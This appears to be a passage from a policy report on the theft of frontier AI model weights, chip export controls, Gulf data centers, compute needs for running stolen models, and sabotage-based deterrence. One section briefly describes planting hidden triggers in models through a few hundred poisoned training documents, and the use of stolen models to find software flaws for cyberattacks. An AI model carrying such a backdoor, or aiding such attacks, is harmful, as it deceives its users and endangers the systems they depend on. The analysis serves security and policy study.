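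| Human intelligence | Some, because local staff and their families are within the host's reach, while employees at headquarters are as exposed as before |

Keeping the chips in one country does little to prevent the kinds of attacks that are publicly known. Neither the hacker who got into OpenAI's messaging systems nor Linwei Ding, who took source files from Google, needed a data center abroad. According to the indictment Aschenbrenner quotes, Ding pasted the files into the Notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his own account. But a government that stole from a data center on its own soil would be well placed to keep the theft secret, so such cases may be missing from the public record.

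American data centers also contain foreign hardware. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that those built with today's supply chains could contain components that China has tampered with for spying or sabotage, and that moving production to the United States would take years. China now supplies few of the finished machines that Americans buy, but a server from Mexico or Taiwan can contain Chinese parts.

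Location does even less to protect methods, which RAND considers far harder to contain than weights. Bringing more of the industry to one city will not stop methods from leaking. Aschenbrenner himself thought in 2024 that these leaks were a more urgent problem than stolen weights, and he described them happening in San Francisco, where researchers talked at parties and outsiders could look through office windows.

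### How much could location help?

A simple model shows when location matters. Suppose a developer has ten data centers at home, each with a 0.5% chance of losing the weights in a given period, and ten abroad, each with a 2% chance. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that someone steals the weights through the company's own network or staff, wherever the chips are. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

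1 − 0.8 × 0.995¹⁰ × 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 38%

Moving the ten foreign sites home reduces the total risk of theft to 28%. Leaving them abroad and halving the risk from the company's network and staff reduces it nearly as much, to 30%. But if one of the ten foreign hosts is determined to take the weights and has a 50% chance of succeeding, the total rises to 68%. These inputs are invented, but with similar ones, avoiding a single hostile host matters far more than bringing every chip home.

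Concentrating chips increases the danger of theft when several developers share a building or a cloud company, as they often do, because one successful intrusion could then reach several models. Adding chips to a building does not make the model stored there more valuable, since a thief needs only one copy. But a developer with fewer sites can protect each one better.

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) compares securing AI model weights with securing Los Alamos, the secret town in New Mexico where the United States designed the atomic bomb, and concludes that securing weights would take even more effort. Los Alamos was about as concentrated as a project can be, yet the Soviet Union got the bomb's design, partly from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked there.

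### The January 2025 rule

The clearest American attempt to control chips and weights together was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, but companies had until May 15 to comply. The rule required a license to send advanced AI chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any country, with exceptions that depended on the destination.

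| Destination | Terms for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| 18 close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Generally no license for companies headquartered there or in the United States, if the buyer certified that it would follow the rules |
| More than 100 other countries, including the Gulf states, India and Poland | No license for up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year; licenses for larger orders up to a national total |
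| China, Russia, other arms-embargoed countries and Macau | Presumption of denial |

Each country in the middle group had a cap of 790 million TPP (total processing performance, the measure BIS uses for chips) through 2027. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's summary, puts this at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A government could double its cap by giving the United States security assurances.

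Data center companies could avoid the national limit by getting BIS's approval. An approved company from the middle group could have the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in a country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027. BIS set these limits to stay about 12 months behind the clusters it thought the most advanced models would need.

#### Limits on American companies

Companies from the United States and the 18 partner countries could apply for a single approval to build data centers almost anywhere. In return, they had to limit how much of their computing power they placed abroad:

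- An American company could place no more than 50% of its AI computing power outside the United States.
- A company from any of the 19 countries could place no more than 25% outside that group.
- It could place no more than 7% in any one country outside the group.

An American company with a million H100e would therefore have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 outside the partner countries, with at most 70,000 in a single country such as the United Arab Emirates.

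The 50% limit would probably have changed little at first. The United States has 72% of the world's AI computing power and China has 10%. If American companies own nearly all the chips in the United States and almost none in China, they keep at least 80% of their computing power at home (72% out of the 90% outside China). The 7% limit would have mattered more, because it made a few very large foreign campuses harder to build.

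These percentages did little to prevent theft, because 70,000 H100e could hold 1,750 copies of a model that needs 40 H100s. They limited what a host government could do by seizing the hardware, since a government with a small share of a company's chips could not train a frontier model as quickly as the company could. A separate set of conditions protected against theft.

#### Conditions on weights

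These were the first American export controls on model weights, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025). They covered unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European Union's threshold for safety evaluations. Anyone could still publish weights, and foreign customers could use American models over the internet.

An approved company could not train a covered model outside the 19 countries without BIS's permission, although it could fine-tune one there, using up to 25% as many operations as the original training. It could store the weights in a middle-group country only if a company from the 19 countries owned or ran the site and the site met a long list of security conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security required, among other things:

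- storage of the weights on devices that no other organization used
- no windows in the rooms that held the servers, and either constant patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response
- a program to detect insider threats, and no unescorted access for anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services
- a limit on how fast data could leave through every interface that could reach the weights

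Under the BIS rule, users could reach a model only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface if data could leave fast enough to extract the weights within six months. For a one-terabyte model, that threshold is about 0.5 megabits per second, enough to serve roughly 300 people at once. Almost any public service would have exceeded it. RAND adds limits on outgoing data at its fourth security level, but it calls for hardware to enforce them, which BIS did not require.

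Thieves do not apply for export licenses, so the control worked by giving the owner of the weights new duties. A developer that kept its weights in the United States exported nothing, so the rule gave it no reason to improve its security there. If American developers' defenses are as weak as the Financial Times' sources believe, an approved site in a partner country could have been better guarded than the developer's own headquarters.

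#### From non-enforcement to repeal

In late January 2025, Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) advised companies to prepare for the rule, predicting that the concerns behind it would continue to motivate Trump's officials. But on May 13, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would repeal the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

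The Commerce Department said that the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies. According to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate that the rule had sent 120 nations the message that they could not count on American AI. The European Commission objected that the rule put some EU members in the lower group. Nvidia and AMD argued that the rule could push countries toward Chinese suppliers. These complaints were mainly about the limits on chips, and few concerned whether a foreign data center that holds frontier weights should meet a security standard.

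Formal repeal took another 18 months. A copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile still contained the 50% limit in August 2026, although nobody had to obey it. The Commerce Department drafted a replacement early that year. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that the draft offered quick approval for up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. An organization that wanted 200,000 or more in one country would have had to get security assurances from its government and invest in American AI infrastructure. The department withdrew the draft in March.

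BIS repealed the 2025 rule in November 2026, as part of its rule on renting chips. The new rule does not limit how much of its own computing power an American company can place abroad. Older license requirements for about 40 countries remain, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

The repeal appears to leave no American export control written specifically for weights. Trade-secret and computer-crime laws still punish thieves who can be caught, but that helps little against a foreign intelligence service. The government can attach security conditions to individual chip licenses, but these don't cover sites that need no license. Otherwise, developers and their cloud companies decide how well to protect weights abroad.

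### The Gulf campuses

President Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia on the day his administration abandoned the rule. During the trip, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia promised up to $1 trillion of investment in the United States and secured 18,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Phenomenal World's *The Arab monarchies turn to Silicon Valley* (2026).

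The Emirati company G42 is building the Abu Dhabi campus, and American companies are to run the data centers. OpenAI and Oracle operate the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE. This division matters for theft because G42 is close to the Emirati state. When the two governments made the deal, G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, was also the UAE's national security adviser.

The old limits would have made the campus very hard to build. Epoch AI's rough estimate for the campus in 2030 is 20 million H100e. For that to be 7% of one company's computing power, the company would need 286 million H100e, about 40% of what the world might have by then. So several large American companies would have had to share the campus.

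#### What has the UAE promised?

The UAE agreed to align its national security rules with American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Tom's Hardware reports that the Gulf licenses also required the buyers to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar they spent at home. In July 2026 BIS gave the UAE a more favorable export status, which lets approved organizations get chips without a license.

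Most of these public terms are about keeping chips out of China, which an inspector can check by counting servers. Checking that nobody has copied a file is much harder, and a promise to prevent diversion does not clearly cover theft by the host's own intelligence service.

By late 2026 the campus held little to steal or seize compared with what was planned. The schedule announced in 2025 had only 200 megawatts, 4% of the total, running by the end of 2026, enough for roughly 300,000 H100e at about 670 watts each. Epoch AI's list of planned sites puts most of the remaining capacity in 2029 and 2030. War has made attacks on data centers a more pressing worry, but it has not ended the region's ambitions, as *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) argued in April.

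#### Is the campus a good idea?

Supporters say the Gulf will build large data centers anyway, and that it is better for American companies to run them with American chips than for Huawei to supply them. The region also has money and energy to spare. Aschenbrenner rejected the energy argument because he thought the United States could generate enough power from natural gas if it relaxed its rules. The Cipher Brief's *Security will be a Critical Aspect of New AI Center* supports the project but warns that it gives adversaries new chances to get at both the chips and the algorithms that run on them.

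Seizure is probably the less likely danger, because it would be public and the UAE would lose its supply of new chips, spare parts and American engineers. Developers can also prepare for it by keeping the decryption keys for their weights in the United States. After a seizure, the developer could refuse to send keys to any server that restarted, and the stored files would be useless. An attacker could get only the weights already loaded into running chips, and would have to attack the hardware directly to do so.

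A host country that secretly copied the weights could have the model without losing the partnership. American operators make this harder because most people with logins would work for American companies, but the operators don't control who guards the gate, maintains the power supply or issues visas.

How much the UAE could gain depends on which models American companies keep there. The 2025 rule would have required companies to get BIS's permission to train a frontier model at the campus, and would have let American-run sites store and serve one only if they met its security conditions. With the rule gone, companies such as OpenAI decide which models to keep there, within whatever terms their chip licenses contain.

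## What could a state with few chips do with a stolen system?

A state that steals a model's weights can skip training but still needs chips for inference. A shortage of chips can therefore make theft more tempting, because the state could not train such a model itself, but less rewarding, because it cannot run many copies.

Published opinions differ on which effect matters more. *CloakLM* warns that a competitor could serve a stolen model "at negligible marginal cost". Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that stolen weights lose some of their value as developers get more of a model's ability from inference, because theft doesn't reduce the cost of inference. Which view is right depends on how many copies the thief wants to run, and for what purpose.

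### How many copies can a thief run?

Running a model takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight that helps to produce a token. Many recent models use only some of their weights for any one token, and engineers call these the active weights. Suppose that the stolen model has 200 billion active weights, and that an H100 achieves 20% of its 16-bit peak of about 10^15 operations per second. Its output is then

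(0.2 × 10^15) ÷ (2 × 200 × 10^9) = 500 tokens per second

One H100 provides enough arithmetic for ten copies of the model if each copy writes 50 tokens a second, which is much faster than anyone reads. A "copy" here means one stream of work, such as an AI agent doing one task. Many copies can share a single stored set of weights.

| Chips running the model | Copies at 50 tokens a second | Tokens a day |
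|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100e | 10,000 | 43 billion |
| 200,000 H100e, a tenth of a Chinese stock of 2 million | 2 million | 8.6 trillion |
| 1.4 million H100e, a tenth of an American stock seven times as large | 14 million | 60 trillion |
| 14 million H100e, that whole American stock | 140 million | 600 trillion |

The sevenfold gap between the two countries stays the same whatever the size of the model, but it depends on the estimates of national chip stocks. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power, and a tenth of the American total would run 32 million copies.

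A leak from DeepSeek allows a rough check on the formula. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that it had about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that this fleet could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with DeepSeek's larger V4 model. Four thousand B200s equal about 9,100 H100e. If the model has 50 billion active weights, which is a guess, the formula gives 1.6 trillion tokens a day. Cunningham's figure should be higher because it includes text the model reads, which chips process faster than text it writes.

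The number of copies depends much more on the size of the model than on how well the thief uses the chips. The next table compares the assumed model with two Chinese models, Meituan's LongCat 2.0 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, and with the ten-trillion-weight model that Dean expected American developers to have by early 2027 (*Compute Forecast*, 2025). The last column assumes one byte per weight.

| Model | Active weights | Copies on 1,000 H100s at 10%, 20% and 40% of peak speed | H100s needed to hold all the weights |
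|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat 2.0 | 48 billion of 1.6 trillion | 21,000; 42,000; 83,000 | 20 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion of 2.8 trillion | 9,600; 19,000; 38,000 | 35 |
| Assumed stolen model | 200 billion of 3 trillion | 5,000; 10,000; 20,000 | 38 |
| Dean's model for early 2027 | All 10 trillion | 100; 200; 400 | 125 |

#### Memory

One H100 can do the arithmetic for ten copies of the assumed model but has only a small part of the memory needed to hold it. Forty H100s could hold the weights and do the arithmetic for 400 copies. But each copy also needs memory for the text it is working on. Dean's figures imply 25 gigabytes per copy, for 20,000 tokens of text and a very large model. At that rate, 1,000 H100s in five groups of 200 would have room for about 2,600 copies, instead of the 10,000 that their arithmetic would allow. Newer designs store this text more compactly, so the true number is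 probably in between.

To produce each token, a chip has to read the weights and the stored text from memory, so inference often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. This helps a Chinese thief, because Huawei's chips are closer to Nvidia's in memory than in overall performance. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 chip equals about two of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in memory, three to five in inference, and eight to ten in training a frontier model. A thief who takes finished weights avoids training the model, the task at which Huawei's chips are furthest behind.

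The thief would still have to adapt software written for American chips, but Chinese engineers already have experience with this kind of work. Huawei's older 910C chip, for example, does not directly support the 8-bit number format in which DeepSeek trains its models, so DeepSeek converts the models to another 8-bit format.

### How much computing power does theft save?

The final training run uses only part of the computing power needed to develop a model. Cunningham suggests that it may take a fifth or less of the total, with experiments and later training taking the rest. Stolen weights contain the results of all this work.

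If the final training run took a fifth of a project's computing power, a project on the scale of GPT-5 would need about 105,000 H100s for three months, or 5% of China's stock. One on the scale of Grok 4 would need about 800,000, or 40%. Both figures rest on Epoch AI's speculative estimates of the final runs. China could already spare the chips for the smaller project, so stealing a model like GPT-5 would mostly save it time and research effort. Stealing a model like Grok 4 would also save it a lot of scarce computing power.

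A state with only 10,000 H100e would need more than two and a half years to complete the smaller project. If it stole the weights, it could run up to 100,000 copies of the assumed model on the same chips right away. Relative to its size, such a state would save far more by stealing than China would.

### Cyber operations and weapons research

The uses that most worry governments need the fewest chips. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, a simulated attack on a whole network could use 100 million tokens. A thousand H100s running the assumed model could generate that many tokens about 430 times a day. The chips would cost $34 million at their release price and draw about one megawatt, which is easy to hide. The November 2026 rule lets a Chinese company rent roughly 760 H100s without a license in most foreign data centers, and those could run up to 7,600 copies of the model.

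Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* that cyber operations are a growing reason for China to steal American AI. Anthropic had not released its Mythos model to the public, so China would have to steal the model to learn what it could do. Lohn added that AI developers hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws, which makes the companies even more attractive targets.

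The United States could use its larger stock of chips to find the same flaws first, but Lohn points out that writing a fix is easier than installing it everywhere. Some machines cannot easily be restarted, and some fixes cause crashes. An attacker can also study a published fix to work out the flaw, then attack whoever is slow to install the fix. Running seven times as many copies of an AI system does little to speed up updates at a hospital or power company that takes months to install them.

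Attackers have already used AI models in this way. Lohn describes a Chinese attacker who linked about twenty AI models, each with its own task, and used them against real victims. The techniques were ordinary, but the models could try many of them. But in April 2026 Lohn judged the danger that AI would greatly increase China's ability to break into systems to be "more hypothetical than realized".

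Harder tasks could take more computing power because the model has to reason for longer. If each problem takes 100 times as much, 1,000 H100s can work on 100 problems at once instead of 10,000. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* argues that terrorist groups would struggle to pay for that much inference. A state could pay for it. Ord also acknowledges that a thief with only a few tasks, such as getting information about chemical or biological weapons, can use a lot of computing power on each one. Weaker models would then be good enough. Building such a weapon also takes laboratories, materials and skilled people, which extra chips cannot replace.

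A shortage of chips therefore gives little protection against the most dangerous uses of a stolen system, especially when the thief is a state.

### Military planning

An army that wanted 100,000 copies of the system to read intelligence reports, compare plans and play out war games would need about 10,000 H100e, or 0.5% of China's stock. Continuously analyzing video from drones and satellites could take far more chips. But the number of chips is unlikely to be the main limit on ordinary staff work.

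Trust may be a bigger problem. Lohn cites American research showing that as few as 250 documents in the training data can plant a hidden trigger in a model. He also points to leaked Anthropic code that contained a routine for poisoning models trained to copy the company's product. A thief cannot ask the developer what went into the training data, and testing may not reveal a trigger that only a particular phrase activates. Commanders might accept that risk for a hacking tool but not for a system that recommends targets.

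### Serving a whole economy

OpenAI serves about a billion users and in 2025 divided its computing power roughly evenly between inference and research, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Half of its stock at the end of that year was about 850,000 H100e, or more than 40% of China's stock. Much of that inference was for short conversations. Running one copy of the assumed model all day for each of 100 million office workers would take 10 million H100e, five times what China has.

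A state that cannot buy more chips is limited by how many it has, even though *CloakLM* is right that each copy of a stolen system costs little to run. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs ten copies, each copy costs 20 cents an hour. The state's chips are also probably in use already. If China moved its chips from its own models to a stolen one, it would gain only the difference in quality between the two.

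A thief could distill the stolen model into a smaller one that takes less computing power to run. By the upper estimate, three Chinese companies collected 160 billion tokens from Claude. The assumed model could generate that many in under four days on 1,000 H100s. The thief would also have the model's token probabilities, which outside copiers lack. The smaller model would lose some ability, but far more people could use it on the same chips.

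### Automated AI research

Using a stolen model to develop better models takes the most computing power, because copies of the model need chips for their experiments as well as to run. A copy that proposes a better training method has to test it by training a model.

The most detailed published estimates come from AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario about two fictional rivals, the American company OpenBrain and the Chinese company DeepCent. In Dean's forecast for the scenario, the leading company at the end of 2027 uses only 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers. Another 35% goes to their experiments, 22% to generating training data and 20% to training. Dean does not expect the 6% to rise, because extra researchers would have too few chips for their experiments.

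If China devoted 200,000 H100e to such a project and divided them the same way, it could run about 120,000 copies of the assumed model, with 70,000 H100e for their experiments. The chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could run about a million copies, with 595,000 H100e for experiments. China could use all its chips to run 2 million copies instead, but that would leave none for experiments.

The scenario also assumes that extra AI workers bring sharply diminishing returns. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times human speed, but its methods improve only four times as fast as they would without AI help.

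A very capable model might need fewer experiments because it chose them better. Nobody has shown how many experiments this could save. Better choices would help the thief make progress but not overtake the developer, which has the same model and more chips.

### The theft in AI 2027

In the scenario, China steals OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2, in February 2027. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, puts China about six months behind before the theft. By August, DeepCent is running the stolen model and has trained it further, but is progressing at half OpenBrain's speed, mainly because it has fewer chips. The theft has by then cut China's lag to two months, but China will probably fall further behind.

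Some of the assumptions have held up well. Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that companies had sold about 20 million. Dean also assumed China's share would stay at about 12%, which is close to current estimates of the share that Chinese companies use.

Other assumptions look weaker:

- **One national project.** By August 2027 in the scenario, almost all of China's AI computing power works for DeepCent. Dean expected this merger to begin around the middle of 2026. In late 2026, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent were still ordering their own chips. A thief who had to share China's chips with several competitors would progress more slowly than DeepCent.
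- **The number of copies.** Dean has 400,000 H100e running 300,000 copies of a ten-trillion-weight model at 230 tokens a second. At two operations per weight, this would take about 3.5 times the chips' 16-bit peak. Chips that calculate with 4-bit numbers could manage it only by running close to their limit. Dean worked from memory speed and not arithmetic, so the number may be several times too high for both countries.
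- **The timing.** In July 2025 the forecasters moved their median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers back by about a year and a half, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility.

The claim that a thief's progress would depend on its chips still holds after these corrections. In the scenario, DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's computing power and progresses at half its speed, but the half-speed figure is a guess. A real thief with less computing power could fall behind faster.

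### How soon does a stolen model go out of date?

If Chinese models are four to eight months behind, a model that China stole on the day its developer finished it and got running a month later would stay ahead of China's own models for three to seven months. A copy of a model that had already been on sale for half a year might be worth almost nothing to China.

The advantage lasts longer after an unusually large advance. Officials were worried about Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, and in early November 80,000 Hours still described an equally good Chinese model as months away. So a state that stole Mythos in the spring would have had at least six months with a model that no Chinese developer could match.

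How long a stolen model needs to stay competitive depends on its use. A few weeks with a better model could be enough to find hundreds of software flaws, which remain useful until someone fixes them. A company that builds a service on the stolen model needs it to stay competitive for longer. An AI research project has to keep improving the model, which takes chips. In the AI 2027 scenario, the American government first responds to the theft by preventing another one, so China has to train its later models itself.

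### Are stolen insights worth more than stolen weights?

A state that steals insights can skip some experiments but still has to do the training run. Suppose that developing a model takes 100 units of computing power, 80 for experiments and 20 for the final run. Stealing the weights saves all 100 units, but only for that model. If stolen insights make half of the experiments unnecessary, they save 40 units on the first model. If they also save 40 on each of the next two, the total is 120, more than the stolen weights saved. In practice the savings would shrink as the insights aged and competitors discovered them independently.

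This suits a state with some chips but too few for a full research program, which describes China fairly well. Its developers have to cut experiments, but Chinese chips can probably handle the training run. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips could complete a run the size of Kimi K3's in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days. Meituan says it trained LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham finds the claim plausible, but nobody outside the company has verified it.

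Insights are much less useful to a state that cannot train a large model. In AI 2027, Russian spies regularly steal American methods but get little use from them because Russia has no major AI project. Stolen weights would be more useful to such a state because it could run the model on a few dozen chips.

Insights are also easier to steal than weights because they are much smaller. Dean compares a kilobyte of insights a month with two terabytes of weights. A state with a serious AI program would therefore have good reason to steal insights all the time and save the riskier theft of weights for a model far ahead of its own.

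### Does a shortage of chips make theft more tempting?

For most uses, better weights make each chip more productive, so a thief with more chips gains more. Suppose a stolen model gets 1.5 times as much useful work from each chip as the best model the thief could otherwise run. A state with 2 million H100e gains the equivalent of another million, which would cost $34 billion at the H100's release price. A state with 10,000 gains the equivalent of 5,000, worth $170 million. A top-priority operation that cost $1 billion, the largest budget RAND assumes for its strongest attackers, would pay off for the first state but not the second.

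Export controls can raise or lower this gain. If they halved China's stock to 1 million H100e, the gain would halve too. But the controls might also hold back Chinese developers so much that the stolen model did twice as much useful work per chip as their own, instead of 1.5 times. The gain would then be a million H100e again, and China would have as much reason to steal as before. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

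China also has mixed motives for stealing a frontier model. Lohn argues that it has been competing mainly to spread cheap, adequate models as widely as possible, while American companies compete to build the most capable ones. Beijing also blocks American AI services and worries about depending on foreign technology. A government with those priorities has less use for the best model, but Lohn thinks this is changing as leading models become useful for cyber operations. Security professionals whom Dean polled anonymously largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030.

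A shortage of chips mostly increases a state's temptation to steal a model for cyber operations. The state needs only about a thousand chips to use the stolen model, so even much tighter chip controls would hardly reduce what it could gain from theft. If the controls also prevented it from training an equally good model, theft might be its only way to get one.

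## How do other governments respond to the concentration?

A state that cannot build, copy or steal an AI system as good as America's could try to stop American companies from finishing their systems. It could also withhold materials those companies need, or negotiate limits on both sides. China can try all of these. Most other countries have little leverage, so they have to choose whose chips and models to depend on.

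### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state should expect sabotage if it comes close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rivals might fear that this state will dominate them, or that it will lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Either prospect could seem worse than the risks of an attack, so they would sabotage the project, by hacking if possible and by bombing data centers if necessary. Since every government can foresee this, the paper argues, each holds back from a bid for dominance. It calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war.

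Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, evaluate MAIM as a counterpart to nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate, so it can wait until it is attacked, whereas under MAIM a state has to strike before its rival finishes its AI project, when it may not know how close the rival is. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that great powers facing threats of this kind have sometimes started preventive wars.

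*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* objects that MAIM does not lead to a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no side can do better by changing only its own choice. But every game with a finite number of players and choices has an equilibrium if players can randomize their choices. The objection makes more sense as a claim that mutual restraint is not an equilibrium because each side would gain by racing.

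Whether a state would gain by racing depends on the stakes and the chance of sabotage. Suppose the state values success at 100, a sabotaged attempt at −20 and holding back at 0. Racing is then better on average than holding back unless the chance of sabotage is above 83% (100 ÷ 120). Sabotage requires the rival to notice the project in time, decide to attack and succeed. If each of these has an 80% chance, the chance of all three is 51%, so the state races.

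The result changes if sabotage could lead to war. If the state loses 200 instead of 20 from a sabotaged attempt, a 33% chance of sabotage is enough to deter the state. So the threat of losing a project may deter very little, and most of the deterrence has to come from fear of war. That also makes the policy dangerous if deterrence fails.

#### Can a rival see what is happening?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Satellite images can show a large data center but not what its chips are computing. A training run the size of GPT-5's would use roughly 21,000 H100s, only about 7% of a site like Colossus 1, and from outside it would look much like running models for customers.

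A government would therefore need spies or hackers inside the developer to learn how far a project had progressed. The same people could sabotage the project, or copy its weights and methods. MAIM works best when developers are poorly protected against espionage, which is also when theft is easiest.

#### Can a rival still reach the project?

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how better security creates a problem for deterrence. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. RAND's highest security level, SL5, would move developers in this direction. If the American government adopted SL5 to stop theft, it would also take away China's milder ways of interfering, and China would have to either accept the project or bomb it.

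The choice would be slightly less stark than that, because a data center also depends on power lines, substations and cooling equipment, which are harder to protect than a server room. But an attack on a power station could black out a city, so the country that suffered it might not consider it mild.

#### Could both sides keep an attack limited?

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make clear in advance how they would respond to a threatening project. They also want data centers built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its AI lead into a permanent advantage. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage rival projects whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that their proposed measures would make this temptation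 less dangerous.

The reply answers critics who think MAIM would create the danger, but its premise is open to doubt. In 2026, China was only four to eight months behind by most measures, and its government was negotiating with Washington over tariffs. A government that expects to catch up has little reason to risk a war. Sabotage becomes more likely if China falls much further behind or believes an American project will be decisive.

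### Are concentrated chips easier to sabotage?

Having most of the world's chips makes a country harder to sabotage in one respect. American chips are spread across many buildings. If China had 2 million H100e and the United States seven times as many, destroying a site the size of Colossus 1 would eliminate about 2% of American computing power, while the same loss would eliminate 15% of China's. An American developer whose training run was interrupted could also resume from its last saved copy of the weights on chips rented elsewhere, while a Chinese developer would have fewer places to go.

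Hendrycks and colleagues argue against an American crash program to build superintelligence modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. They warn that a decisive project at one huge site would be easy to see and would give rivals both a target and a reason to attack it.

A missile strike on a data center in Texas would carry a greater risk of escalation than one on a campus in Abu Dhabi, because it would hit the territory of a nuclear power. Keeping chips in the United States therefore gives some protection against open attack. It gives much less against hacking, especially because Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and a serious flaw in Nvidia's software could affect data centers everywhere at once.

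The timing of an attack matters more than any of this, because once a developer has finished a model, it can keep copies in several places, and each can run on a few dozen chips. Destroying a large data center would then reduce how widely the developer could use the model, but the developer would still have it.

### China's control of rare earths

China can also put pressure on the United States by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals, several of which are used in the strong magnets in electric motors. It did so in 2025 in response to American tariffs, cutting supplies to the United States and other countries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In September 2026 the two governments were still discussing how to bring shipments back to "appropriate levels".

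Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) finds that China's hold on raw materials, magnets and batteries threatens the supply chains for industrial robots, humanoid robots and self-driving vehicles. Cutting off these supplies would therefore hurt companies that build AI-controlled machines more than those that train models. It would still matter to a US president, because carmakers and other large employers need the same magnets.

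Rare earths are a faster means of pressure than chips, because China can tighten or relax its export licenses within weeks, whereas building chip factories to match Taiwan's would take years. But restricting exports encourages customers to open mines and magnet factories elsewhere, just as American chip controls encourage China to make its own chips. Rhodium Group argues that China needs foreign markets to profit from AI beyond the models themselves, which gives other countries leverage if they act together.

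The evidence is mixed on whether fear of Chinese retaliation weakens the chip controls. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed action against Megaspeed to avoid trouble with Beijing. But the Commerce Department released its rule on renting chips on November 16, 2026, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

### Taiwan

Almost all advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory. Lawfare describes the old theory that this gives the island a "silicon shield", because a Chinese attack would interrupt supplies that China needs too. American export controls may have weakened the shield by limiting China's access to Taiwan's best chips, which leaves China with less to lose if the factories stop.

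RAND ran an exercise with US officials and representatives of industries that use chips to examine the disruption that would follow a Chinese attempt to take control of Taiwan. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* reports that the participants found there were generally no good short-term responses. RAND concludes that the countries best able to withstand such a disruption have the upper hand.

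By Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate, that is the United States, with China 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in the supply of semiconductors. Epoch AI modeled both a shock in Taiwan and a separation of the two economies, using input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. The tables can reveal dependence that direct purchases miss. Suppose a carmaker spends 2 cents of every dollar of its output on chips and 10 cents on electronic parts, and the company that makes the parts spends 20 cents of every dollar on chips. The carmaker then depends on 4 cents' worth of chips, 2 bought directly and 2 inside the parts. If A is the table of direct purchases per dollar of output, the standard formula for all the steps together is

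I + A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹

where I stands for the final product itself and each further power of A goes one step back in the supply chain.

China's greater exposure is plausible because it makes so much of the world's electronics, but the estimate covers the effect of all chips on the whole economy. The United States would lose more AI chips than China. If the world adds about 35 million H100e in 2026 and the United States receives 78% of them, a year without Taiwan's factories would deprive it of roughly 27 million H100e, almost twice the 14 million assumed above for its existing stock.

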